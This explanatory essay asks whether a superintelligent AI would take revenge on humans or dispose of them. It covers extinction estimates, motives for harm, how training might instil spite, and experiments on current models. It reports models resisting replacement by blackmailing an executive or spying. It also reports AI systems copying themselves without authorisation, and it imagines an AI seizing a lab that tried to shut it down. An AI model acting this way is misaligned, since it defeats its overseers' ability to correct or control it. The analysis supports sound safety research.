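# Would a superintelligent AI retaliate against humanity or dispose of it, and would everyone share the same fate?

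## The dispute and the reasons an AI might have for harming people

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. These systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals or behaviour go against what their developers intended. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, began to warn of such an event in May 2023, when he left Google partly so that he could speak freely. That week he told EmTech Digital, a technology conference, that he had no simple solution and that competition between companies and countries made it naive to expect development to stop. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he does express hope that people can cooperate to stop a takeover, because it would be "bad for all of us" and "we're all in the same boat with respect to the existential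 threat."

On CNN, Hinton compared an AI takeover to a nuclear war, which everyone loses, and said China and the United States should therefore be able to reach an agreement, as BigDATAwire reported in *AI Threat 'Like Nuclear Weapons,' Hinton Says* (2023). In *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, Bennett and Cuevas report that he also said countries had collaborated to make nuclear war less likely. A year later he put the point more strongly. He said in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* that no country wants a superintelligence to take over, and that this "will force them to coordinate".

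This same-boat claim has two parts. The first is a prediction of shared exposure, that a takeover would endanger everyone alike, whatever their nationality, wealth or past conduct. The second is a conclusion about shared interest, that everyone therefore has reason to cooperate against the danger. Someone can accept the prediction and still doubt that much cooperation will follow. Hinton himself gave a reason for doubt in the CNN interview, when he explained why he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. He said that if Americans stopped, people in China would not, and that it is very hard to verify who has stopped.

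He also limited the same-boat claim to AI takeover. He told Bennett and Cuevas that some defence departments would like to build machines that "kill people of a particular kind". Such a weapon endangers its targets but serves its owner, so the two do not share the same fate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly divides experts' fears into humans weaponizing very powerful AI and humans losing control of it, and the same-boat claim applies only to the second.

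Even there, the claim that everyone shares the danger can be disputed in several ways. Revenge may be a human trait, in which case a machine would have no reason to turn on anybody. A capable machine might be able to tell wrongdoers from other people and harm only them. Or some people might gain while others lost. Each of these replies, like Hinton's claim, depends on an assumption about why the AI does harm. Innocent people might escape an AI that is punishing someone, but their innocence wouldn't protect them from one that is clearing farmland for solar panels.

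### Hubinger's estimate

The question spread beyond specialists in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at over 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

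PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes more of what Hubinger wrote. He considered the risk from existing models low but worried about rapid advances and systems that improve themselves. He said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, was shocked, and suggested that some of the messaging could be marketing as AI companies prepare to sell shares. That explanation doesn't fit well with a post in which an employee says his company has no plan for its central problem. Hinton had earlier given a similar estimate, a 10% to 20% chance of extinction.

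Hubinger's number is a considered opinion about an event without precedent. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how AI systems would wipe people out, so we cannot tell from his estimate alone whether the danger comes from hostility, fear of human interference or indifference. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reported that Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. Like Hinton in 2023, Jones reasoned that countries exposed to the danger have an interest in cooperating.

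### Intelligence and goals

Both men fear superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea before the technology existed. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes his definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Hubinger's concern about self-improving systems is a version of this argument.

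Distinguishing two kinds of goal helps explain why such a system might act against people. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In Hinton's example, a person who has to get to the airport forms the subgoal of finding a taxi but has no other interest in taxis. An agent "wants" something, in this sense, if it reliably chooses actions that bring it about, whether or not it feels anything. When Bennett asked whether an AI would need some form of sentience to want to manipulate people, Hinton asked him not to confuse the two issues.

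In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave what has become the standard argument against relying on a superintelligent AI to see that killing people is wrong. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent with superhuman intelligence could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

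Bostrom considers the objection that there may be objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them. He answers that an agent might plan superbly yet lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts, or might have another desire strong enough to override the moral motivation. He grants that a very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only what is possible. It does not specify how likely any particular goal is, or imply that engineers could easily install the goal they prefer.

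Hinton made much the same point at a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Two months earlier, he had given an example that shows both the appeal of the view that the two go together and the trouble with it. He imagined an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A moderately intelligent system concludes that it should get rid of people. A really smart one works out that its users wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't intend for it to kill people.

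Intelligence helps by removing one kind of misunderstanding, but a system can know exactly what its users meant and have no final goal of giving it to them. Hinton concluded that more intelligence might make people safer if the AI's main concern were their well-being, but that at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has. He proposed building AI with something like "maternal instincts" (GZERO Media, 2025), which amounts to changing its final goal.

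If almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then so can the goal of making wrongdoers suffer. Whether a particular machine has that goal depends on how people built and trained it. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines. He writes that an alien from an intelligent social species might well resent free-riders, because evolution would have shaped it for group life, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things at all. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would be vengeful, but it doesn't justify assuming that it wouldn't be. Bostrom also allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit its motives.

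### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

People who discuss takeover often conflate three outcomes. In extinction, every human dies. In mass death short of extinction, a large share of humanity dies but some people survive. In disempowerment with survivors, humans permanently lose control over their future, but most or all stay alive.

Public warnings shift between disempowerment, mass death and extinction. Hubinger wrote of AI killing "all humans". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in the same week, was more careful in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He expects people who build superintelligence without better alignment to permanently lose control of it, and he adds that "most people could die" if that happens. He therefore forecasts disempowerment and treats mass death as possible, but makes no claim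 about extinction. He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at roughly 4% over one year and 15% over three, and said that these figures express his subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, literal extinction would follow about 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die on average. This adds about another 25 percentage points, so about half of the people now alive would die in expectation. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A commenter on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly guessed that the chance of a takeover causing billions of deaths is closer to 50% than 99%.

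Estimates of the risk depend heavily on which outcome the speaker means. Multiplying Christiano's 15% by Greenblatt's 25% gives a chance of extinction just under 4%. The two men were not describing quite the same event, so the product is not a forecast, but it does show that a person could share Christiano's alarm about losing control and still think Hubinger's figure for extinction is too high.

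The outcomes also have different implications for the same-boat claim. Extinction gives everyone the same fate by definition. Mass death leaves some people alive, but everyone could still face the same risk beforehand, as they would if a catastrophe killed half of humanity at random. The risk becomes unequal only when something about a person changes their odds, such as where they live, what they have done or what they can do for the AI. Disempowerment leaves the most room for difference because the AI could treat some survivors far better than others, even though everyone would have lost control.

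### Five reasons for harm

What would change a person's odds depends on the AI's reason for doing harm, and there are at least five worth keeping apart.

Retribution is harming someone for a perceived wrong because the agent values the harm in itself. It is one kind of spite, which Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions", where "terminal" means "final". They give three examples. A generally spiteful agent values frustrating other agents' preferences as such. A vengeful or retributive agent values harming agents that it perceives to have wronged it or violated some norm. An agent with group-specific spite values harming those it associates with a particular group.

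Under these definitions, the wrong only has to be perceived, so a retributive AI that is mistaken about the facts would punish people who did nothing. The victim of the wrong could also be somebody other than the AI, since violating a norm is enough. Group-specific spite is more dangerous to innocent people, because membership in the group alone makes a person a target. An AI that began by resenting its developers and came to resent humans in general would have moved from vengefulness to group-specific spite.

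Deterrence is threatening or carrying out punishment in order to change what others do. Macé and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their definition, so an agent that punishes norm violations for instrumental reasons does not count as vengeful for doing so. A vengeful agent would still want to punish even if punishment had no effect on anyone's future behaviour. The preference for punishing perceived wrongdoers is ubiquitous in humans, and probably exists in large part because it is useful as a deterrent. Yet Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and others, who found signs that people do not consciously weigh deterrence when they take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

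The distinction matters in practice because a spiteful agent is harder to bargain with. Most agents see the destruction in a fight as a reason to avoid fighting. A spiteful agent minds the destruction less and finds victory more rewarding, because it likes to see the other side lose. It might not accept a settlement that would satisfy an agent interested only in deterrence.

Threat removal is harming or disabling someone because of what they could do, regardless of what they have done. Soares asks why an AI would "leave clever antagonists at your rear", and suggests that it might also want to stop humans from building rival AIs. Greenblatt lists a related possibility, that an AI with most but not all of the power in the world might kill most people because they still threaten it slightly. Hinton's carbon dioxide example only partly fits this category. The people in it threaten nothing except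 the AI's target, but the AI would kill them because of what they would otherwise keep doing. An AI could have any of these reasons without ill will. The underlying argument, called instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals would give an AI reason to seek safety and power.

An AI might also harm people by taking things they need, or even their bodies, for its own use. Redwood Research mentions AIs disassembling the biosphere for energy and material. The AI would take these things deliberately and be indifferent to the resulting deaths.

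By-product harm is harm that an agent causes as a side effect of pursuing something else. For instance, waste heat from a vast industrial expansion might boil the oceans, even though the AI had no goal involving the oceans or anyone near them. This kind of harm is hard to separate from harm through resource use, since in both cases the AI is not trying to hurt anybody. The difference is that to spare people from resource use, the AI has to give up something it wants, while to spare them from a by-product, it may only have to do the same work more slowly or somewhere else.

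The table sets these five reasons against four things a person might hope to rely on: that they have done nothing wrong, that they are sorry, that they are harmless, and that the AI needs them.

| Reason for harm | Does innocence protect? | Does apology protect? | Does weakness protect? | Does usefulness protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Yes, if the AI judges correctly who did wrong | Perhaps, if remorse weakens its wish to punish | No | Only if the AI values the person's help more than the punishment |
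| Deterrence | Usually, since punishing people who comply gives others less reason to comply | Sometimes, if mercy does not encourage others | Not reliably, since a weak person can still serve as an example | Partly, since the punishment then costs the AI something |
| Threat removal | No | No, unless it changes what the person can or will do | Yes, for as long as the AI is sure of it | Partly, but useful skills can also be dangerous ones |
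| Use of resources | No | No | No; it makes the taking easier | Yes, while the person is worth more to the AI than the resource |
| By-product harm | No | No | No | Yes, if the AI needs the person enough to take care |

Innocence helps only in the top two rows of the table. The hope that a discerning AI would spare decent people therefore depends on its motive as much as its discernment. If an AI is taking land for reasons unrelated to guilt, it could know everyone's record perfectly and have no use for the information.

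Usefulness protects most widely of the four, but that protection may not last. Hinton told the EmTech audience that a digital intelligence might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". Weakness reliably protects people only from an AI that is removing threats, and only if they could neither shut it down nor build a competitor. A subsistence farmer would be safer than a chip designer from such an AI, but not from one that wanted the farmer's land.

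These answers all assume that the AI places no value on the person's life. If it cared even slightly, the lower rows would change most, because keeping people alive might take so little of a very powerful AI's resources. General spite would change the table in the other direction, because neither a clean record nor an apology would help against an AI that values frustrating people for its own sake.

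### One act, several reasons

Suppose a laboratory tries to shut down an AI and fails, and the AI then disables the laboratory by locking out the staff and taking over the machines. It is not immediately clear from the definitions whether this is retaliation, though many people would call it that.

The act fits retribution, since the laboratory had done something the AI might see as a wrong, and deterrence, since other laboratories will hear of it. It fits threat removal at least as well, because the people who tried once could try again. The AI may simply have wanted the computers, in which case the attempted shutdown was a coincidence or, at most, drew its attention to them. It may even have been diverting electricity to its own project, with the laboratory losing access as a side effect.

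The AI's later behaviour would help to distinguish threat removal from retribution, especially what it does once the laboratory can no longer hurt it. If the AI was removing a threat, it has no motive to continue and should leave alone an engineer who took part in the shutdown attempt but has since retired and lost all access. A retributive AI would pursue that engineer. It would have no reason, however, to harm a second laboratory that could shut it down but has never tried. An AI removing threats would have nearly as much reason to act against that laboratory as against the first.

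Publicity is another clue to the AI's motive. Deterrence works only if others learn what happened and why, so an AI trying to deter people would want them to know, and would probably warn them beforehand. An AI removing a threat would usually do better to act in secret, because a public attack alerts everyone else who might interfere. An AI that wanted the laboratory's computers should be just as willing to take them from an organisation that had never opposed it, and willing to leave the laboratory alone once it could get computers more easily elsewhere. If the harm was a by-product of the AI's other activities, the AI would show no interest in whether the laboratory recovered, unless the recovery got in its way.

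The AI's response to an offer would also help reveal its motive. For example, the laboratory might offer to give up its ability to shut the AI down and let the AI verify that it had done so. That should satisfy an AI concerned only with the threat of shutdown, but it would do little for one that wanted the laboratory to suffer and nothing for one that wanted the laboratory's electricity.

Retribution and deterrence are the hardest pair to separate, because effective deterrence can require an agent to punish even when it no longer gains anything by doing so. If an agent makes a threat and then relents, nobody will believe its next threat. Bostrom points out that an agent might for this reason adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal, and Macé and colleagues suggest that a spiteful preference could serve as a commitment device. A costly punishment with no visible benefit is therefore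 weak evidence of vengefulness if others are watching, but much stronger evidence if the AI was sure that nobody could ever find out.

Such a test is hard to set up because an AI more capable than its examiners may realise that they are watching. Macé and colleagues write that researchers still need a clearer idea of what counts as strong evidence for spite and good empirical tests for it, perhaps including ways to interrogate the reasoning behind a punishment. The AI may also have more than one reason. If it disabled the laboratory partly to remove a threat and partly to get the computers, a binding promise never to attempt another shutdown would remove the threat, but the AI would still keep the computers.

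## Is retribution a human trait that machines would lack?

An AI's motives are hard to infer from its behaviour, so it would help to know in advance which ones are likely. According to one popular argument, AI systems will have no desire for revenge unless somebody builds it in, because humans got that desire from natural selection, whereas AI systems are engineered and have never had to survive or reproduce.

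The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued along these lines in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal survive but do not make it want to dominate others. They suggest that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors. In their view, AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Shermer (2017), similarly complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

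Zador, LeCun and Pinker were writing about domination, but their reasoning applies easily to revenge, which also looks like a habit of social animals. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, the sociologist Ellis Cashmore (2026) blames the fear of a machine uprising on our tendency to credit machines with human emotions and drives. As the one exception, he allows that an unfeeling system that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency towards self-preservation.

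In *Careful how you treat today's AI*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2019) considers what might happen if somebody built a machine with a desire for retribution. There is a market for machines with human psychological abilities, and he worries that such a machine might become able to suffer and feel entitled to take revenge on the people who mistreated it. However, a system could also act on a preference for punishing wrongdoers without feeling anything.

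The argument also depends on an assumption its supporters seldom state, that only natural selection or deliberate design could make an agent vengeful. The philosopher Maarten Boudry states a version of it in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), where he writes that he had always assumed natural selection was the only way, or at least the most plausible way, to produce selfishness. If some other process can make an agent vengeful, an AI's lack of evolutionary history is much weaker evidence that it would not be vengeful. Looking at how natural selection made people vengeful helps show whether another process could.

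### Why people take revenge

Animals that live in groups can gain by exploiting each other. According to *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, punishment is a common response among social species because a victim who retaliates may turn the exploiter's gain into a loss. The psychologist Michael McCullough (2015) makes this point in *What Does Revenge Want?*, writing that "revenge wants deterrence".

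This explains why revenge evolved, but avengers need not have deterrence in mind. By the time a victim can retaliate, the harm is done, and retaliation is often dangerous. A victim who weighed up each case would often let the matter drop, and exploiters would learn to expect that. Someone who simply wants to hurt the offender retaliates more reliably, so exploiters have more reason to avoid them.

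Brain scans are consistent with this account but don't prove it. *"An Eye for an Eye"?* reports that retaliation activates the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating rewards, especially when the punishment is effective and not just symbolic. But the reward might be the offender's suffering or the better behaviour the punisher expects to follow, and it is hard to tell which from a scan.

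Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated retribution from deterrence with an experiment in which some punishments could not deter anyone. Two players, a punisher and a bystander, could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money. The trustee then chose whether to return none, a quarter or half of what one of them had entrusted, and a computer set the return to the other. The punisher then received five more francs and could spend any part of them to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for each franc spent.

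The trustee learned of any punishment in half the games, but in the other half it stayed hidden, and the trustee could not infer it from the final payment. The punishers knew this and had to pass a quiz on it.

Their 111 punishers, who each played 54 games against different people, still paid to punish trustees who would not find out. They punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning a fair share. They also punished more when a person had chosen the unfair return than when the computer had, so a dislike of being worse off cannot explain the whole effect. They paid for hidden punishment even when the bystander was the victim, although less of it. Deterrence also mattered, since they punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out. All the punishers were men, with an average age of 23, and the sums were small, but the design rules out deterrence of the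 trustee as a reason for the hidden punishment about as well as an experiment can.

The men's own explanations were less reliable. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence about 3.1 as a motive and retribution under 1.8, but only their deterrence ratings matched how they had played.

In their review *Revenge* (2019), Jackson, Choi and Gelfand note that people deciding how severely to punish focus more on matching the original offence than on preventing another one (quoted by Macé and colleagues). Vengeful people also often feel less safe from future harm than other people do, which would be odd if they took revenge to protect themselves.

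Natural selection probably favoured revenge because it deterred, but it left people wanting revenge even when it can't deter anyone. The same could happen in any process that rewards behaviour without checking the motive behind it.

### How training could make an AI vengeful

Training is a process of this kind. Developers choose a way of scoring a modern AI's behaviour and repeatedly adjust the system so that it scores better, rather than writing its goals directly into it. As with natural selection, several different motives could produce the same high-scoring behaviour, and the system may end up with one that its developers did not intend. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could lead to spite, including the retributive kind.

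AI systems might acquire spite because it can be useful as a commitment device. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who would rather crash than let the other win has an advantage if the other knows it, because the other will then swerve. Training that includes many such contests could reward accepting large losses to hurt an opponent. But spite gives this advantage only if others know about it. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work by Dekel and others in which selection does not favour preferences about other agents' welfare if nobody can observe them. Spite is therefore more likely to arise this way in AI systems that can inspect each other or build up reputations than in systems that meet as strangers.

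Competition can also reward harm directly. Suppose that several agents play a game and the developers keep only the one with the highest score. An agent can improve its chance of being kept either by raising its own score or by lowering the others' scores. If two agents are tied at 50 points, a move that takes one point from the first and five from the second lets the first win by 49 to 45. If the developers had judged each agent on its own total, the same move would have been a mistake.

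Agents in this kind of competition learn something closer to generalised spite than to retribution, because their rivals need not have done anything wrong. If the agents competed in groups for scarce resources, they might instead learn to value harming outsiders. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to hurt others is rare in humans, but hostility to other groups is more common and seems to have played a large part in historical genocides.

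An AI could also learn vengefulness from people. If its developers train it to imitate someone who often retaliates for no benefit, a desire to retaliate is one of the simplest motives that would reproduce the behaviour. The men in the Zurich experiment retaliated in this way, and an AI that learned from their choices might become more vengeful than one that learned from their explanations. Imitation seems the most relevant route for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

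In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that a model of this sort only appears to have human motives. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier's point that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will produce text that suits a rogue AI, just as it will declare its undying love in a romance. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire for revenge from a vengeful paragraph. But an AI that can act could still do real damage while playing the part of a wronged employee. Experiments can test how often present models behave like this.

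The remaining route is faulty generalisation, in which a system learns a rule that works in training and then applies it where it fails. Human vengeance offers extreme cases, such as the belief, mentioned by Macé and colleagues, that sinners deserve eternal torment. That punishment is far more severe than anything our ancestors could have carried out to protect themselves. Someone who knew only that evolution had favoured retaliation would hardly have predicted this belief.

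Macé and colleagues present all four as possible mechanisms, and do not claim to have observed them in AI systems. They say their view of the danger would change with evidence about how developers train AI, or with a finding that neural networks don't learn motives based on other agents' satisfaction or frustration, even after long training alongside them. In the meantime, they suggest precautions that take little effort, such as judging agents on absolute instead of relative performance, replacing zero-sum games, and filtering vindictive examples out of the training data. They do not want to eliminate punishment, because an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit.

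### A punishment that training never corrects

One of their examples of faulty generalisation shows how an excessive punishment could survive training without anybody wanting it. It involves grim trigger, a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates until the other player defects, and then never cooperates again.

Suppose that two AI systems play the same game many times. Each earns 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. After every round there is a 90% chance that the game continues. Two players who always cooperate can expect 30 points each (3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 and so on). Now suppose one player uses grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. A player who defects against it from the start earns 5 points in the first round but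 at most 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14. A well-trained system therefore learns not to defect against grim trigger.

A much milder strategy, in which the injured player refuses to cooperate for just two rounds and then forgives, would also have deterred the defection. The table compares the expected totals under the two strategies, counting from the round in which the defection would occur.

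| Response to a defection | Each player's total if nobody defects | Defector's total after one defection | Punisher's total after one defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate again | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| Refuse for two rounds, then forgive | 30 | 28.6 | 23.6 |

When nobody defects, the harsh and mild strategies earn the same score. Training can only adjust a system based on what happens during training, so once defections have died out, nothing pushes the system from the harsh strategy towards the mild one. The system could finish training with a disposition to punish without limit, and neither it nor its developers would have seen the consequences. If somebody then broke an agreement by accident in the outside world, the punishment would begin.

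The right-hand column shows that after a single defection, a player using grim trigger scores more than 14 points lower than one using the forgiving strategy. If players sometimes defected by mistake during training, forgiving systems would score better, and training would favor them over harsh ones. Macé and colleagues call this a toy example, and the result holds only if training becomes so orderly that provocations practically disappear. Developers could deliberately add provocations, but they would have to think of the right ones.

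A system might also follow a harsh policy such as grim trigger as a fixed rule, with no desire to see anyone suffer. Macé and colleagues suggest how such a desire could develop. If "harm whoever defects" is simpler for a network to learn than calculating how much punishment each case needs, training may settle on the simpler motive. Something similar seems to have happened in humans.

### Competition and domestication

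Some AI systems also win out over others outside training, as companies decide which to develop further and customers decide which to buy. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this process is a form of natural selection. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, he holds that natural selection requires only variation, the retention of traits across generations, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI systems differ from each other, new versions inherit features from old ones, and some spread more widely than others.

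Hendrycks expects competition to favor selfish AIs. He imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and competitors will copy it. This can happen even if nobody wants selfish AI. It wouldn't be enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, because less altruistic ones would outcompete them.

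If Hendrycks is right, the premise that AI systems are not products of natural selection is false. But an AI can be selfish in his sense without being vengeful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. One of its examples is an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers and may not even believe it did anything wrong.

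To be useful, revenge also requires an offender who can be deterred and two sides that are likely to meet again. Those conditions might hold between rival AI systems of similar strength. They would hold less well between a superintelligence and humans, because the superintelligence could prevent humans from interfering again. Market competition might therefore produce AIs that retaliate against each other but have no special interest in punishing people.

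In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give the best-developed reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and usually kill a dog that attacks people or stop it from reproducing. Blind selection, as in the wild, tends to produce selfishness, but when humans control reproduction, the result depends on what they want. AI is still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to build and release, and GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing and copying itself in the wild.

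Fierce competition between companies need not change this. Boudry's essay for general readers gives the example of airlines, which compete hard but have become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Governments may want lethal weapons, but even hostile governments have no use for a weapon that turns on its makers. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and a military could do the same with AI.

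In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with dogs too reassuring. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. They argue that animal breeders selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which had no effect on whether humans stayed in charge, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does affect it. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player and no harder to control. That example shows that skill alone doesn't create a wish to escape, but a program that only chooses chess moves has few opportunities to escape.

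In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI can select only on outward behaviour, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. The grim-trigger example is such a failure. The system hides nothing, and its developers approve of everything they see it do, but they have never seen it provoked. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers may not understand what they are selecting, but answers that dog breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. Those breeders could learn from their mistakes, however, because a single bad dog could not do much damage, whereas an AI that controls important systems might.

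Boudry's deeper objection is that machines don't have the kind of goals that evolved creatures have. An animal's drives persist across situations and serve its own survival, while a program's goals are narrow and depend on context. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. One reader of the essay objected that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period keeps getting longer. If that continues, the contrast between animal drives and program goals will become less clear.

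Both sides agree about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They claim that this ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible, not that it evolved. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of humanity. In such a population, AIs might meet repeatedly as rough equals and gain by exploiting each other, which are the conditions in which revenge evolved among animals.

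### How much the argument can establish

The evolutionary argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that an AI need not be vengeful. Anyone who predicts that an AI will punish humanity for its treatment of machines has to explain where the motive would come from. Training might produce that motive in several ways, of which imitation of humans currently seems the most plausible.

Even if no AI were vengeful, the other reasons for harm would remain. Boudry and Friederich say their paper does not cover instrumental convergence. Zador and LeCun go further and conclude that an accidental takeover is unlikely, but instrumental convergence does not depend on an evolved drive for dominance. According to a reply to Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI safety specialists also warn against projecting human traits onto machines. Many of them worry because a mind so unlike ours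 could behave in ways we cannot predict.

Natural selection gave people the capacity for forgiveness as well as the desire for revenge, probably because people lose out when they feud with a valuable partner. If an AI lacks the desire for revenge because it never evolved, then by the same reasoning it also lacks mercy and sympathy, unless somebody builds them in or it learns them from us.

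## What present AI systems do when they are threatened or wronged

Researchers can put today's language models in situations where a person might retaliate and record what the models do, but they cannot run these tests on a superintelligence. Because today's models learned from human writing, the experiments also help show whether AI systems learn to take revenge by imitating people.

### Punishment in repeated games

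The simplest provocation is a single betrayal in a game. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had three OpenAI models play ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, as in the grim-trigger example. One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, never cooperated with it again. The researchers labelled the choices F and J so that words such as "betray" could not influence the model. They got the same result when they reordered or relabelled the options, or changed points to dollars or coins.

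This looks like grim trigger, but self-interest would produce it too. In a game with a known last round, a player can defect in that round without fear of a response. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As Akata and colleagues acknowledge, constant defection is therefore the equilibrium strategy, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Defecting also earned GPT-4 more points, because this opponent went on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

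When the researchers told GPT-4 in one sentence that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, it began cooperating again in round three instead of defecting in retaliation for the rest of the game, as it otherwise did. A player interested only in its own points would have kept defecting, because exploiting an opponent who makes mistakes still scores more. People also forgive more readily when they know that a defection may have been an accident. GPT-4 may have learned this from human writing, or it may have taken the remark as a hint about how to play. The result slightly eases the worry that an accidental breach of an agreement would set off endless retaliation, although outside the laboratory there may be nobody to explain that the breach was an accident.

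The researchers used settings that make a model give almost the same answer every time, so the result is closer to one observation than to a sample of many players. Other models have played more generously. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, partly against opponents that cooperated at random, and found all three more cooperative overall than people.

In some of the games in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), each round had a 5% chance of being the last, so games lasted 20 rounds on average and players never knew in advance which round would be final. This is a better setting for studying retaliation than a game with a known last round, because players always have to consider how their moves could affect later rounds. But according to the paper, the wording of the instructions heavily influences how a model plays,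 so retaliation in these games is poor evidence of a settled desire to punish.

### Blackmail by a model facing replacement

Losing a few points is a mild provocation, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how models respond to a threat to their continued operation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the scenario. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

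Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive stopped the shutdown. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), most of the models engaged in blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers removed less harmful options. The tests therefore show what models may do when cornered, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

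Retribution is a poor explanation for blackmail. The model offered to stay silent if the executive let it survive. An agent that wanted him to suffer would have had no reason to offer him a way out. Blackmail is closer to deterrence, and here it was meant to remove the threat of replacement. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* interprets the behaviour as instrumental. A model cannot pursue its assigned goal after a shutdown, so it has reason to resist one.

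The model may also have been continuing a story. An affair, a secret in the inbox and a deadline are common elements of a thriller, and blackmail is a predictable next step.

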